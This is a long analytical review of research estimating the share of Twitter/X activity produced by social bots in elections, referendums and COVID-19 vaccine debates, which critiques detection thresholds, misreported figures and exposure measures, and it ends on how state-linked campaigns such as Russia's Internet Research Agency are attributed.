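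Some later papers misreport these results. *Studying Fake News Spreading, Polarisation Dynamics, and Manipulation by Bots* (2021) credits Bessi and Ferrara with finding around 19 million bots in the week before the election. That is nearly seven times the number of accounts in their data, which don't cover that week. Bessi and Ferrara could not tell who ran the bots, so their count can't be used to estimate the size of Russia's covert operation that year.

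### The Brexit referendum

Two studies counted bots in the debate before Britain's referendum of 23 June 2016 on leaving the European Union, and neither used Botometer. Howard and Kollanyi (2016), in *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, collected about 1.5 million tweets by 313,832 accounts from 5 to 12 June. They classed an account as showing "heavy automation" if it posted at least 50 times a day, or 350 times in the sample. Such accounts posted 14 per cent of the tweets. Since each posted at least 350 tweets, there were at most about 510 of them, or 0.2 per cent of all accounts. Howard and Kollanyi acknowledge that some may have been people who tweeted a lot. Accounts that openly called themselves bots posted only about 0.1 per cent of the tweets.

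The Leave and Remain sides used automation to about the same extent. Heavily automated accounts posted 14.7 per cent of the tweets that used only Leave hashtags and 15.1 per cent of those that used only Remain hashtags. Automated Leave tweets outnumbered automated Remain tweets by 97,431 to 28,075, but Leave tweets outnumbered Remain tweets by about the same ratio overall.

The study is often quoted for another finding, that fewer than 2,000 accounts, each with at least 100 tweets in the week, posted 32 per cent of the traffic. Howard and Kollanyi write that most of these accounts were not bots, and 100 tweets a week is only about 14 a day. Yet *Characterizing Long-Running Political Phenomena on Social Media* (2019) states that political bots generated almost a third of all content about Brexit.

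Howard and Kollanyi also looked at the ten most active accounts and were almost certain that seven were bots. The top account on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, only reposted other people's messages. Another of the ten seemed to be a pro-Palestinian bot that its operator had switched to posting about Brexit.

For *The Brexit Botnet and User-Generated Hyperpartisan News*, Bastos and Mercea (2019) collected about 10 million tweets that 794,949 accounts posted from two weeks before the Brexit referendum to two weeks after it. When they later checked which accounts had disappeared, 40,031 had become private or were no longer there under the same name. About two-thirds of these had only changed their names. The other 13,493 had been blocked by Twitter or deleted by their owners.

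Several signs suggested that many of these accounts were automated. Some 83 per cent were less than two years old, compared with 43 per cent of the accounts that stayed active. More than half had posted only reposts about the referendum. They were more active than other users before the vote, and their activity fell sharply afterwards, though some of that fall is inevitable because the accounts were chosen for having disappeared.

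The vanished accounts leaned towards Leave, which 41 per cent of their tweets supported, compared with 31 per cent of active users' tweets. But they made up only 1.7 per cent of the accounts and posted 63,797 tweets, under 1 per cent of the total. They often helped spread messages but never started a chain of 1,000 reposts, which active users did nearly a hundred times.

In a follow-up, *The Public Accountability of Social Platforms* (2018), Bastos and Mercea report that Twitter acknowledged removing 71 per cent of the 13,493 accounts for breaking its rules on spam. This is better evidence of automation than a bot score, though a person can also break these rules by hand. At least two of the accounts belonged to people: the right-wing provocateur Milo Yiannopoulos and a campaigner for the anti-EU party UKIP. Both were at the centre of the vanished accounts' network.

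The two Brexit studies disagree about individual accounts. Bastos and Mercea were not confident that @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay were bots, because they found original posts by both. They also found that some of the automated traffic was commercial. The most reposted message in their data said its author had voted "in" and received a flag for their profile picture from Brndstr, a company in Dubai that makes bots for advertising campaigns. A version for "out" voters was the third most reposted.

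### The leaked Macron documents

On 5 May 2017, two days before the second round of the French presidential election, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. Jack Posobiec, an American far-right activist, shared the link on Twitter, and so did WikiLeaks, which said it had not verified the files. Users claimed that the files proved tax fraud. Official investigations found that the documents were genuine but found no evidence for the allegations.

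Ferrara (2017), in *Disinformation and Social Bot Operations*, collected nearly 17 million tweets about the French presidential election from 27 April to 7 May 2017. About 350,000 of them, or 2 per cent, contained #MacronLeaks or one of four related hashtags. Botometer was too slow to score all two million accounts and could not score deleted ones, so Ferrara trained a simpler classifier on ten facts from each account's profile, such as its number of tweets and followers and whether it still had the default design.

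The classifier labelled 18,324 of the 99,378 accounts (18 per cent) in the #MacronLeaks discussion as bots. These posted an average of 2.9 tweets each, compared with 3.8 for people, so they produced about 15 per cent of the tweets. Ferrara suggests that the operators kept the volume low to avoid detection, but many of the "bots" may instead have been people with sparse profiles.

In tests on accounts with known labels, the classifier was right 92 per cent of the time. Ferrara also looked up the 15 most active suspected bots about three weeks after the vote. Twitter had suspended seven and restricted two, and the owners of another four had deleted their accounts. Ferrara counts these 13 as correctly identified, although accounts run by people also get suspended or deleted.

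The signs of coordination are more convincing. Seven of the suspected bots had names ending in "2020" and behaved identically, and seven more had names ending in "_1337", a spelling that hackers use for "elite". Some accounts were created in early November 2016, promoted the American far right for a week around the US election, and then posted nothing until the Macron leak. Ferrara took this as a sign that a black market in reusable political bots might exist. It would be odd for several people to stop posting and start again together, though one person could abandon an account for six months.

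The campaign had almost no activity until the end of April, then peaked at nearly 300 tweets a minute on 5 and 6 May, briefly approaching the volume of the ordinary election discussion. But the tweets were mostly in English, and the most common words in participants' profiles included "Trump" and "MAGA" (his slogan "Make America Great Again"). Ferrara concludes that the campaign reached mainly foreigners who already followed far-right politics, and few French voters.

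### The Catalan referendum

Among these cases, the referendum on Catalan independence of 1 October 2017, which the Spanish government opposed and the police tried to stop by force, had the highest reported share of bots. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets by 523,000 accounts from 22 September to 3 October. Their classifier, the same kind used in the French study, labelled nearly one in three accounts as bots. These accounts produced 23.6 per cent of all posts and 38.8 per cent of replies.

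Stella and colleagues report that in tests their classifier found 99 per cent of bots but also wrongly flagged 12 per cent of people as bots. Correcting for these error rates would lower a bot share of 33 per cent to about 24 per cent. The true share could be lower still, because detectors usually do worse on new accounts than in tests. The team checked random samples of the labels but doesn't report how many were wrong.

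Stella and colleagues then divided the roughly 12,000 accounts with the strongest ties into two camps. Bots made up 18 per cent of the supporters of independence and 12 per cent of the opponents. Both figures are well below one in three, so the classifier had flagged a much larger share of the accounts with weaker ties.

About a fifth of all interactions went from bots to people, and three-quarters of these were reposts. Bots mostly interacted with people who had many connections. When volunteers for independence became angry about police violence on the day of the vote, the tone of the bots' reposts changed with theirs. Human coders who read 2,413 tweets found that the bots mainly passed on headlines from popular news accounts.

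Stella and colleagues nevertheless conclude that bots were "bombarding" supporters of independence with violent content and that their operators meant to fuel conflict. They base this partly on hashtags that appeared together with words such as "fight", "shame" and "dictatorship". They contradict themselves on where these associations came from, first writing that they all came only from bots, and elsewhere that this was true only for the hashtag #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") and that people contributed to the rest. The study measures whom the bots reposted and mentioned, but it has no data on what appeared in anyone's feed, so it doesn't measure the exposure its title refers to.

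### Brazil from 2018 to 2022

Most election studies cover a few weeks, but *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) covers nearly four years of Brazilian politics, from 30 August 2018 to 30 June 2022. The period includes the election that the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro won on 28 October 2018, most of his term and the early run-up to the next election. Their dataset contains more than 315 million tweets that mentioned candidates, campaign hashtags or the electoral authorities. Bal and Pacheco used the accounts' existing BotometerLite scores to compare bots and people at thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They give no overall bot share.

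At the two lower thresholds, only 5 to 10 per cent of the bots' posts were original tweets, and the rest were mostly reposts and replies. At a threshold of 0.9, the share of replies among bots' posts rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent after the 2018 election, while for people it stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. Bal and Pacheco interpret the rise as a tactic for breaking into conversations. But far fewer accounts meet the 0.9 threshold, and Bal and Pacheco don't say how many. If the number was small, a few very busy accounts could have caused the change.

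At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the bots' average tone hardly changed, while people's rose and fell with political events. At 0.9, the bots' tone varied more than people's. Bal and Pacheco suggest that the most bot-like accounts were more aggressive, but the average at 0.9 covers fewer tweets, so it would also vary more by chance.

The researchers compared the subjects of bots' and people's tweets only for October 2018, with a threshold of 0.5. A topic model sorted each group's tweets into 20 topics, which the researchers named with help from ChatGPT. They conclude that bots kept returning to Bolsonaro while people discussed more candidates and issues. The evidence they print is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they list only five topics for each group, and Bolsonaro's name is among the typical words of two topics in each. One of the bots' topics is about the rival candidate, Fernando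 Haddad.

### What the cases have in common

| Vote | Tweets collected | How bots were identified | Bot share of accounts | Bot share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | 20.7 million | BotOrNot, threshold 0.5, on the 50,000 most active accounts | 15% (extrapolated) | 19% (extrapolated) |
| Brexit, very active accounts | 1.5 million | At least 50 tweets a day | At most 0.2% | 14% |
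| Brexit, vanished accounts | 10 million | Disappeared after the vote | 1.7% | Under 1% |
| Macron leak, 2017 | 350,000 | Classifier with ten profile features | 18% | About 15% |
| Catalonia, 2017 | 3.6 million | Similar classifier | Nearly 33% | 23.6% |
| Brazil, 2018–2022 | 315 million | BotometerLite, three thresholds | Not given | Not given |

The two Brexit studies covered the same debate, but the share of tweets attributed to bots is at least 14 times as large in one as in the other. The table therefore does not show that Catalonia had more bots than Britain.

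Researchers who counted bots on both sides of a vote found them on both. The side with more bots in total usually also had more human supporters on Twitter, as Trump and Leave did. The Brexit accounts that vanished leaned further towards Leave than other users did, and the Macron leak campaign was one-sided because its hashtags attacked one candidate. These two cases suggest that some operators took sides, but not that bots in general favour the right.

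The timing of bot activity also followed no common pattern. Bots posted more steadily than people during the American debates, but in Catalonia both groups posted far more on the day of the vote. Activity in the French campaign surged for two days because of the leak.

The most consistent finding is that bots repost and reply more than they write original posts. This finding is partly circular, because several of the detection methods treat frequent reposting as a sign of automation. The Brazilian result is less affected by this problem, since BotometerLite doesn't analyze what an account posts. Howard and Kollanyi also saw the pattern in individual accounts they examined by hand.

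The figures for the United States, Catalonia and Brazil each rest on one classifier, and those in the first Brexit study rest on a rule about volume. Only the second Brexit study and the French one have independent support, and it covers far fewer accounts than their headline figures. In Britain, Twitter's removals support the findings for about 9,600 accounts, which posted well under 1 per cent of the tweets. In France, the evidence is removals, matching names and simultaneous reactivation, and among the examples Ferrara describes it covers at most a few dozen of the 18,324 accounts. These smaller numbers have the best evidence, but they are not upper limits, because Twitter surely missed some bots.

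Many of the people who discussed these elections and referendums on Twitter could not vote in them. Bastos and Mercea located 482,193 of the accounts that tweeted about Brexit, and identified only 30,122 (6 per cent) as being in the United Kingdom. A bot could therefore post a great deal about a referendum while mostly addressing people outside the country.

### Elections on X since 2023

Measurements from X are harder to compare with these. *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024) cites a 2023 study of a million tweets around a Republican debate and an interview with Trump, which identified more than 1,200 bot accounts that spread false stories. That count doesn't establish the bots' share of the tweets, which might have been a tenth or almost none.

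*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured what X showed its users during the 2024 US presidential election. Starting in October, the researchers ran about 120 accounts of their own, divided into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and neutral groups. In each session, they recorded the 500 to 700 tweets in an account's feed. Earlier studies lacked this kind of exposure data, but it doesn't show whether bots wrote the posts.

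X also made the work harder by switching off the feeds of accounts that followed nobody. At first it did this after seven days, so the researchers had to keep opening new neutral accounts. During the election period, it began switching off the feeds as soon as an account opened. After election day on 5 November, the researchers had about ten older neutral accounts left out of 30.

Researchers can no longer repeat Bessi and Ferrara's 2016 procedure, because free searches of Twitter have ended and Botometer's archive has no scores for accounts created for the 2024 campaign. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a paper on researchers' access to data under EU law, still takes examples of election bots from the US elections of 2016 and 2020 and the French election of 2017.

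The same restrictions apply to the US midterms of November 2026. Anyone estimating the bot share has to buy posts or collect them by other means, and use a different detector. If the result were 10 per cent, nobody could tell from that number alone whether bots had become rarer since 2016 or the new detector flagged fewer accounts.

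## How much of the conversation about COVID-19 and vaccines came from bots?

Estimates of the share of accounts that were bots in conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines range from about 4 to 45 per cent. The highest estimate comes from a university announcement that gave no data. Researchers who looked for the main sources of false claims found that they were mostly prominent people. A team that estimated what ordinary users could have seen found hardly any posts from bots.

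### Vaccines before the pandemic

The best-known early study, *Weaponized Health Communication* (Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues, 2018), concerns the older dispute about routine vaccines. It compared tweets from known bots and trolls with randomly chosen tweets from the same period, July 2014 to September 2017. The bots and trolls came from seven public lists, which included accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency.

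The Russian trolls and the more sophisticated bots tweeted about vaccines more often than average users did, and gave equal attention to both sides. "Content polluters", accounts that spread adverts and malicious software, posted anti-vaccine messages 75 per cent more often than people did. Obvious spam bots posted them less often than people did. According to George Washington University's *Research Finds Bots and Russian Trolls Influenced Vaccine Discussion on Twitter* (2018), one member of the team thought the polluters used anti-vaccine messages to get people to click on adverts and malicious links.

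The 75 per cent figure compares rates and is not a share of the conversation. If 8 per cent of people's vaccine tweets opposed vaccination, for example, then 14 per cent of content polluters' vaccine tweets did. The polluters could still have posted only a tiny share of all anti-vaccine tweets.

Broniatowski and colleagues also used Botometer on the accounts behind a random sample of vaccine tweets. They counted accounts with scores below 0.2 as people and those above 0.8 as bots, but 93 per cent of the tweets came from accounts with scores in between or no score. These accounts posted the highest proportion of anti-vaccine messages. In their introduction, the researchers describe these accounts as showing malicious behaviour, but in their discussion they rightly concede that most may not be malicious. A middling or missing score is not evidence of malice.

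The surgeon David Gorski made a similar criticism in *Are Russian bots being used to sow division over vaccines?* (2018), a post on the blog Respectful Insolence. He pointed out that some human campaigners tweet so much that Botometer might give them middling scores. The numbers were also small, with 9,985 tweets in the sample and 899 in the comparison of known bots and trolls.

The most publicised part of the study was about Russian trolls, who had used the hashtag #VaccinateUS to argue both for and against vaccination. Broniatowski and colleagues read the tweets with this hashtag, of which there were 253 according to MedCity News (2018). One blamed vaccines on the Illuminati, a secret society in conspiracy theories. Broniatowski called the hashtag "the anatomy of a failed information campaign" and said that almost nobody except the trolls responded (Vanian, 2018, *Why a Russian Anti-Vaccine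 Trolling Operation Failed to Resonate on Twitter*).

In an interview that KQED republished, Broniatowski argued that the even split between the two sides was still dangerous, because most Americans support vaccination and a balanced stream of tweets makes opposition look more common than it is. But this study did not measure how many people saw the tweets, so it cannot show how many could have been misled.

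### What ordinary users could have seen

To estimate this, Adam Dunn's team started with Twitter users instead of tweets (Dunn, 2020, *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation?*). They sampled 53,188 active users in the United States, recorded which accounts each one followed, and matched those accounts with about 21 million vaccine tweets from January 2017 to December 2019. They counted a vaccine tweet from an account the user followed as a potential exposure.

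Counting potential exposures to tweets can give a very different result from counting the tweets themselves. Suppose 50 bots post 200 vaccine tweets each and a newspaper posts ten. The bots have posted 99.9 per cent of the tweets. Among 1,000 users, 600 follow the newspaper and two follow one bot each. The newspaper's tweets then produce 6,000 potential exposures and the bots' tweets produce 400, about 6 per cent of the total. The typical user could have seen ten tweets from the newspaper and none from a bot.

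In Dunn's data, the median user had 757 potential exposures to vaccine tweets over almost three years, or about five a week. Of these, 27 were critical of vaccines and none came from bots. A quarter of users had at least 12 potential exposures to vaccine tweets from bots, or only about four a year.

Dunn's team also found that about 37 per cent of users retweeted a tweet about vaccines at least once, 4.5 per cent retweeted one that criticised vaccines, and 2.1 per cent retweeted one posted by a bot.

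For 5.8 per cent of users, most of the vaccine content they could have seen was critical of vaccines. In this group, 35 per cent had retweeted vaccine-critical content, compared with fewer than 3 per cent of other users. They were also more likely to have retweeted bots, but only 8.8 per cent had done so. Dunn therefore argues that researchers should pay more attention to the communities where people encounter criticism of vaccines and less to bots.

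Potential exposures include tweets that users never saw, because nobody reads every tweet from every account they follow. The measure also leaves out tweets that users found through searches, trending topics or recommendations. Errors in identifying bots add to the uncertainty. The recheck by Gallwitz and Kreil suggests that most of the accounts Dunn's team labelled as bots belonged to people. If so, exposure to real bots was even lower, unless Botometer also missed many of them.

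The two vaccine studies don't contradict each other. Some bots can post about vaccines unusually often while most users follow none of them.

### The Carnegie Mellon announcement

Two months into the pandemic, headlines reported a much larger estimate from Kathleen Carley's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed BotHunter. The laboratory had collected more than 200 million tweets about the coronavirus since January 2020. At a seminar on 31 March, Carley said that about 45 per cent of the users in the discussion were "more than 50% likely to be bots". The blog post *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020) quotes this sentence and a report by the journalist Karen Hao, which put the share at 45 to 60 per cent of accounts, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Carley considered normal for elections and disasters.

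Carnegie Mellon University publicised the research in May in *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*, which states that bots made up 82 per cent of the top 50 "influential retweeters" and 62 per cent of the top 1,000. It also says that misinformation campaigns using bots were fuelling much of the discussion, and that the activity matched "the Russian and Chinese playbooks", though the team could not identify who was responsible.

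The announcement describes the detection method only in general terms, with no threshold or error rate. The software used an account's followers, how often it tweeted and the accounts it was connected to through mentions. Carley gave two signs of a bot: tweeting faster than a person could, and appearing in one country and then in another a few hours later. The announcement also doesn't make clear whether the "influential retweeters" were the accounts that reposted most or those whose posts other people reposted most. If they were the heaviest reposters, a high bot share would be unsurprising, because software can easily repost in bulk. Either way, the top 1,000 accounts could not represent all the accounts that posted the 200 million tweets.

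In a passage about the campaign to "reopen America", the announcement attributes 66 per cent of the tweets to accounts that were possibly people with bot assistants, and 34 per cent to accounts that were definitely bots. These figures make no sense as written, because they add up to 100 per cent and leave no tweets for ordinary people. They may have referred only to tweets from suspected bots.

The 45 per cent figure also changed as it spread. NPR's report, which Michigan Public carried, applied it to accounts in the headline and to tweets in the text. The Independent's headline, *Covid-19 conspiracy bots could be responsible for half of all virus tweets*, applied it to tweets. Simonton (2020), in *CMU researchers show most Twitter accounts tweeting about the coronavirus are bots*, changed "nearly half" to "most". CNN's *Twitter accounts discussing ‘reopening America’ may be bots, research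 finds* applied the claim only to the debate about ending lockdowns, as the original press release seems to have done. The release's web address, which appears under a summary of Forbes' *Bot Army Behind ‘Reopen America’ Push On Social Media, Study Finds* (2020), refers to nearly half of the accounts in that debate. These are different claims, and a high share of bots in the lockdown debate would not establish a high share in all discussion of the coronavirus.

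### The objections and what followed

Darius Kazemi looked for a paper, data or code behind Carnegie Mellon's claim and found none, according to The New York Times' *Who's a Bot?* (2020). Kazemi argued that such a large claim needed extremely good evidence, and noted that the laboratory's earlier studies had counted an account as a bot if it scored 60 per cent or more. Kazemi considered Ferrara's pandemic study a better example because it named its search terms and methods and shared its data. Kazemi checked some of Ferrara's accounts and doubted that they were bots, but nobody could check Carnegie Mellon's accounts in this way without public data.

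Twitter's Yoel Roth said the company had seen no evidence that nearly half of the accounts discussing COVID-19 were bots. Twitter told CNN that it had challenged 4.3 million accounts in these discussions for "spammy or manipulative behaviors". Without the total number of accounts involved, we can't use that figure to confirm or refute the 45 per cent estimate. Twitter also had a commercial interest in a low estimate.

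The political scientist Brendan Nyhan made a different objection, that researchers should measure exposure instead of counting tweets. This objection would apply even if Carnegie Mellon's count were accurate.

Carley told The New York Times that the team was holding back its data until publication because others had once used its data to publish first. Twitter's terms of service were another concern, although they allowed researchers to share tweet and account IDs for peer review. Carley said the team had released early findings because journalists and colleagues were asking and the public needed to know.

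Carley also stressed that bots are not harmful in themselves. In the laboratory's data on that summer's Black Lives Matter protests, bots mostly supported the protesters, and they often just reposted news or messages from health authorities.

The laboratory later published other work on bots in the pandemic, but it doesn't seem to have published a paper showing how it arrived at 45 per cent. The closest is Ng and Carley's 2025 study, which includes conversations about the coronavirus and about reopening America. With a BotHunter threshold of 0.70, the study found its highest bot share, 43 per cent, in the 2020 US election, so the shares in both pandemic conversations were lower than the one Carley announced. The stricter threshold may explain the difference, since the 45 per cent included every account with a score above 0.5. Even if these scores were accurate probabilities, an account that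 scored 0.55 would have a 45 per cent chance of being a person.

### Published bot shares side by side

Two more studies, both using Botometer, provide figures from 2021. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* examined Spanish-language tweets for and against vaccination. Weng and Lin (2022), in *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, examined a week of English tweets about COVID-19.

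| Source | Subject and dates | How bots were identified | Bot share of accounts | Bot share of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn's team | Vaccines, 2017–2019 | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | About 4% | Not given |
| Carnegie Mellon | Coronavirus, from January 2020 | Score above 0.5 | About 45% | Unclear |
| Shi and colleagues | #coronavirus, three days in early 2020 | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | Not given | About 9% |
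| Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez | Four COVID-19 hashtags, March–June 2020 | Botometer, threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 20.9% |
| Zhang, Qi and colleagues | Vaccine brands, December 2020–August 2021 | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | 8.87% | 11% |
| *Bots’ Activity* | Spanish vaccine debate, December 2020–April 2021 | Botometer | 14.31% (for), 16.19% (against) | Not given |
| Weng and Lin | COVID-19, one week in May 2021 | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | 29% as reported | Probably 29% |
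| Zhang, Song and colleagues | #COVID-19, one week in January 2022 | Botometer, threshold 0.5 | 22% | 26.4% |

Weng and Lin's 29 per cent is probably a share of tweets rather than of accounts. They report 34,935 bot accounts, 82,688 human accounts and 2,495 accounts without a score. These add up to 120,118, the number of tweets they collected, so they seem to have counted each account once for every tweet it posted.

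Estimates vary partly because of what counts as a bot. Excluding self-declared bots from Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez's study halves the bot share, to 4.2 per cent of accounts and 10.5 per cent of tweets. The paper's own figures are also inconsistent, since according to its methods section the same threshold labelled about 14 per cent of accounts as bots.

The threshold can make an even larger difference. The median bot score in Zhang, Song and colleagues' sample was 0.26, so a researcher who set the threshold there could have reported that half of the conversation came from bots.

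Differences in tool and threshold don't fully explain why the estimates vary, because the two Zhang teams both used Botometer with a threshold of 0.5 and found bot shares of 8.87 and 22 per cent. One team searched for hashtags naming vaccine makers, while the other used #COVID-19, which news feeds and automatic case counters could attach to every update. Zhang, Song and colleagues also deleted tweets with fewer than 80 characters, which probably removed many short replies between people.

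The length of the sample also affects the share of accounts that are bots. Suppose 20 bots tweet about COVID-19 every day and 80 people do so once every four weeks. Over four weeks, a researcher would collect tweets from all 100 accounts and find that 20 per cent were bots. Over one week, the sample would include all 20 bots but only about 20 of the people, so about 50 per cent would be bots. This could help explain why the study of one week found a much higher share than the study of nearly nine months.

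The table can't show whether bots became more common as the pandemic went on, because nobody applied one method to the same search terms over the whole period. The two highest Botometer figures come from 2021 and 2022, but each sample covers a single week, and Botometer moved to V4 in September 2020.

Errors in Botometer's labels affect all of these figures except Carnegie Mellon's, which may have errors of its own. Weng and Lin, Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez, and the two Zhang teams did not correct their figures for people mistaken for bots. If the vaccine tweeters that Gallwitz and Kreil checked by hand are typical, the real shares are a small fraction of those in the table, plus any bots that Botometer missed.

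### Who spread the misinformation

The share of tweets posted by bots includes harmless tweets as well as false ones. Researchers who study misinformation usually can't check millions of tweets for accuracy, so they look for links to low-credibility sources, websites that raters have judged to repeatedly publish false or misleading claims. This method misses false claims made without a link and includes accurate articles from unreliable websites.

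Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained Botometer, and his colleagues used this approach in a 2021 paper, *The COVID-19 Infodemic: Twitter versus Facebook*. They found that a few accounts had a very large influence on the spread of low-credibility links. Many of these "superspreaders" were connected with the low-credibility websites, and they tended to be verified, which means they were mostly public figures and media outlets posting under their own names.

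*One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* describes the same pattern in almost 300 million English tweets from 2021. On an average day, about 800 verified accounts received roughly 35 per cent of all retweets of vaccine misinformation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccine campaigner who later became US health secretary, received more than 13 per cent.

This study also used BotometerLite to look for bots. The median daily average score was 0.22 for tweets about vaccines in general, 0.25 for tweets with links to low-credibility sources and 0.26 for tweets with links to YouTube videos that were no longer available. The differences are statistically significant, but all three scores are far below the usual threshold of 0.5. Bots may have posted a slightly larger share of the misinformation than of other vaccine content, but these scores don't show that they posted most of it.

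Accounts devoted to the vaccine debate also spread misinformation. *Not just conspiracy theories* examined about 2,000 of the most active vaccine accounts early in the pandemic. Of these, 498 posted mainly about vaccines, and 80 per cent of those 498 were opponents. Opponents shared misleading claims about COVID-19, but so did some supporters of vaccination. The most common subject in both groups was how COVID-19 compared with other diseases such as flu, and the comparison often made COVID-19 seem less serious.

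Some of the leading anti-vaccine accounts may still have been bots. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* used BotHunter and counted 15 and then 16 bots among the top 100 anti-vaccine spreaders around the launch of the first vaccine, but only four later. Even at the peak, 84 of the 100 accounts were not labelled as bots.

Bots also promoted vaccination. The review *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media* cites a study in which 77 per cent of the bots in the vaccine debate were pro-vaccine. In the Spanish-language study, the bot shares of the two camps differed by at most two percentage points, and the pro-vaccine bots had more impact than the anti-vaccine ones. A high share of bots in a conversation about vaccines therefore doesn't mean that misinformation is common in it.

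### Bots as amplifiers and go-betweens

Even if people wrote most of the influential false claims, bots could still have helped to spread them. In *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*, Wentao Xu and Kazutoshi Sasahara investigated this by mapping who retweeted whom in discussions of 5G, Bill Gates, Trump and the World Health Organization. Conspiracy theories blamed the pandemic on 5G mobile phone masts or on Gates. The retweet networks split into separate camps, and Xu and Sasahara suggest that right-wing media accounts and conspiracy theorists contributed to the division. Malicious bots seemed to favour amplifying non-credible information. People influenced its spread more than bots, but Xu and Sasahara considered the bots' contribution too large to ignore.

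Weng and Lin make a stronger claim about bots' indirect influence. They studied the week of 23 to 29 May 2021, when Google searches for "Wuhan lab" peaked. That week, President Biden ordered a new inquiry into the origin of the virus, including whether it had escaped from a laboratory. Weng and Lin treat the idea of a laboratory escape as a conspiracy theory, although the question was unresolved then and still is.

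Weng and Lin built a network in which each retweet connects two accounts. They measured an account's direct influence by how many others retweeted it. Of the top 30 accounts, 22 were verified, including those of politicians, news agencies and the far-right activist Jack Posobiec. For indirect influence, they used betweenness centrality, which counts how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others. If B retweets A, and C retweets B, then B lies between A and C. Botometer could score 29 of the 30 accounts with the highest betweenness, and 19 of those scored above 0.5. They conclude that bots were an essential bridge for spreading the lab-leak theory.

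The data don't support that conclusion, partly because the network was so sparse. It came from a 1 per cent sample of tweets and had 100,113 accounts but only 86,453 connections, so it must have had at least 13,660 separate pieces. The account with the highest betweenness lay on about 440 shortest paths, though the network had some ten billion ordered pairs of accounts. More than 99 per cent of accounts had a betweenness of zero.

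A path in such a network doesn't necessarily trace the spread of a single message either. Twitter's data link every retweet to whoever wrote the original tweet, even if the person retweeting found it through someone else's retweet. An account therefore appears between two others when it has retweeted one of them and the other has retweeted one of its own posts. Those two tweets could be unrelated, such as a joke about masks and a complaint about vaccine queues.

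Most of the sample was also about other subjects. Weng and Lin collected tweets about COVID-19 in general, and "Wuhan" appears 3,903 times in 120,118 tweets, less often than "vaccine", "lockdown" or "India". The names of several supposed bridges suggest that they support India's Congress party. India was going through a severe wave of infections at the time, so these accounts may have been arguing about their own government.

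Riccardo Gallotti, Manlio De Domenico and colleagues tried to account for the size of the audience for false claims, as well as who posts and repeats them, in *Assessing the risks of 'infodemics' in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, a study of more than 100 million tweets from January to March 2020. Their Infodemic Risk Index weights each message by its author's number of followers. For example, if unreliable messages could have reached 1,000 followers and reliable ones 9,000, the index is 0.1. In many countries, waves of unreliable information arrived before infections rose, and more reliable sources became dominant once infections were rising.

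Like Dunn's team, Gallotti and colleagues estimated potential exposure, so their results don't show who read the messages. The New York Times reported that, to check the data, their laboratory validated 1,000 user accounts during peer review, which took 12 people two weeks.

### Outbreaks since COVID-19

Few comparable estimates of bot shares exist for later outbreaks. Researchers could still collect tweets for free when mpox began to spread internationally in May 2022, but free access had ended by the time bird flu reached American dairy cattle in 2024 and measles spread through Texas in 2025. Botometer's archive would miss any bots created for the bird flu and measles outbreaks.

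## Do state-linked campaigns rely on bots?

Most of the well-documented state-linked campaigns on Twitter and X used bots, mainly to repost and like messages, but the account with the most reposts on record seems to have been run by a person. A state-linked campaign is a covert effort to influence opinion that a platform, a government or a research team attributes to a state. That attribution can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't show whether software ran the accounts.

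### How investigators link accounts to a state

Investigators can learn little about who runs an account from its profile and posts, so they look for other evidence, some of the best of which is in the platform's login records. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes an internal X document on one such case. The company had used browser data and IP addresses, which identify internet connections, to trace more than 150 fake accounts to the US military's Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida.

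Outsiders usually can't check this kind of evidence. Twitter (2020) attributed a large network to China because of technical links to accounts it had removed in 2019, but its announcement didn't say what the links were. Platforms also make mistakes. Twitter (2018) connected 3,841 accounts to Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), but the company later decided that 228 of them, about 6 per cent, were more likely linked to Venezuela.

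Accounts may also share infrastructure, such as the email domain their operator used to register them. A shared domain is good evidence of a common operator, but anyone can rent one, so investigators still have to find out who did. Court documents sometimes identify the renter. These can include affidavits, which are sworn statements in which lying is a crime. But an American judge can approve a search on "probable cause", a much lower standard than proof at a trial, and the accused cannot respond first.

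Insiders and leaked documents can reveal information that login records don't contain, such as who gave the orders. For its story on the Pentagon, Reuters interviewed more than two dozen officials, contractors, analysts and researchers. Anonymous sources may be mistaken or have grudges, but a senior defence official also acknowledged the campaign, and a government has little reason to falsely admit to one. However, such an admission doesn't establish which accounts took part.

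All of this evidence concerns who controlled the accounts. It doesn't show whether they were automated, because a login from Tampa could come from a soldier typing or from a script.

### The Internet Research Agency's staff and software

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, described two separate operations that the Internet Research Agency (IRA) ran on Twitter. In one, accounts posed as individual Americans. In the other, a network of bots "enabled the IRA to amplify existing content" (quoted in DFRLab, *Mueller Report Roundup*, 2019). The Justice Department blacked out the section on these botnets before publication, so the public version doesn't explain how they worked (Lawfare, *What the Mueller Report Tells Us About Russian Influence Operations*).

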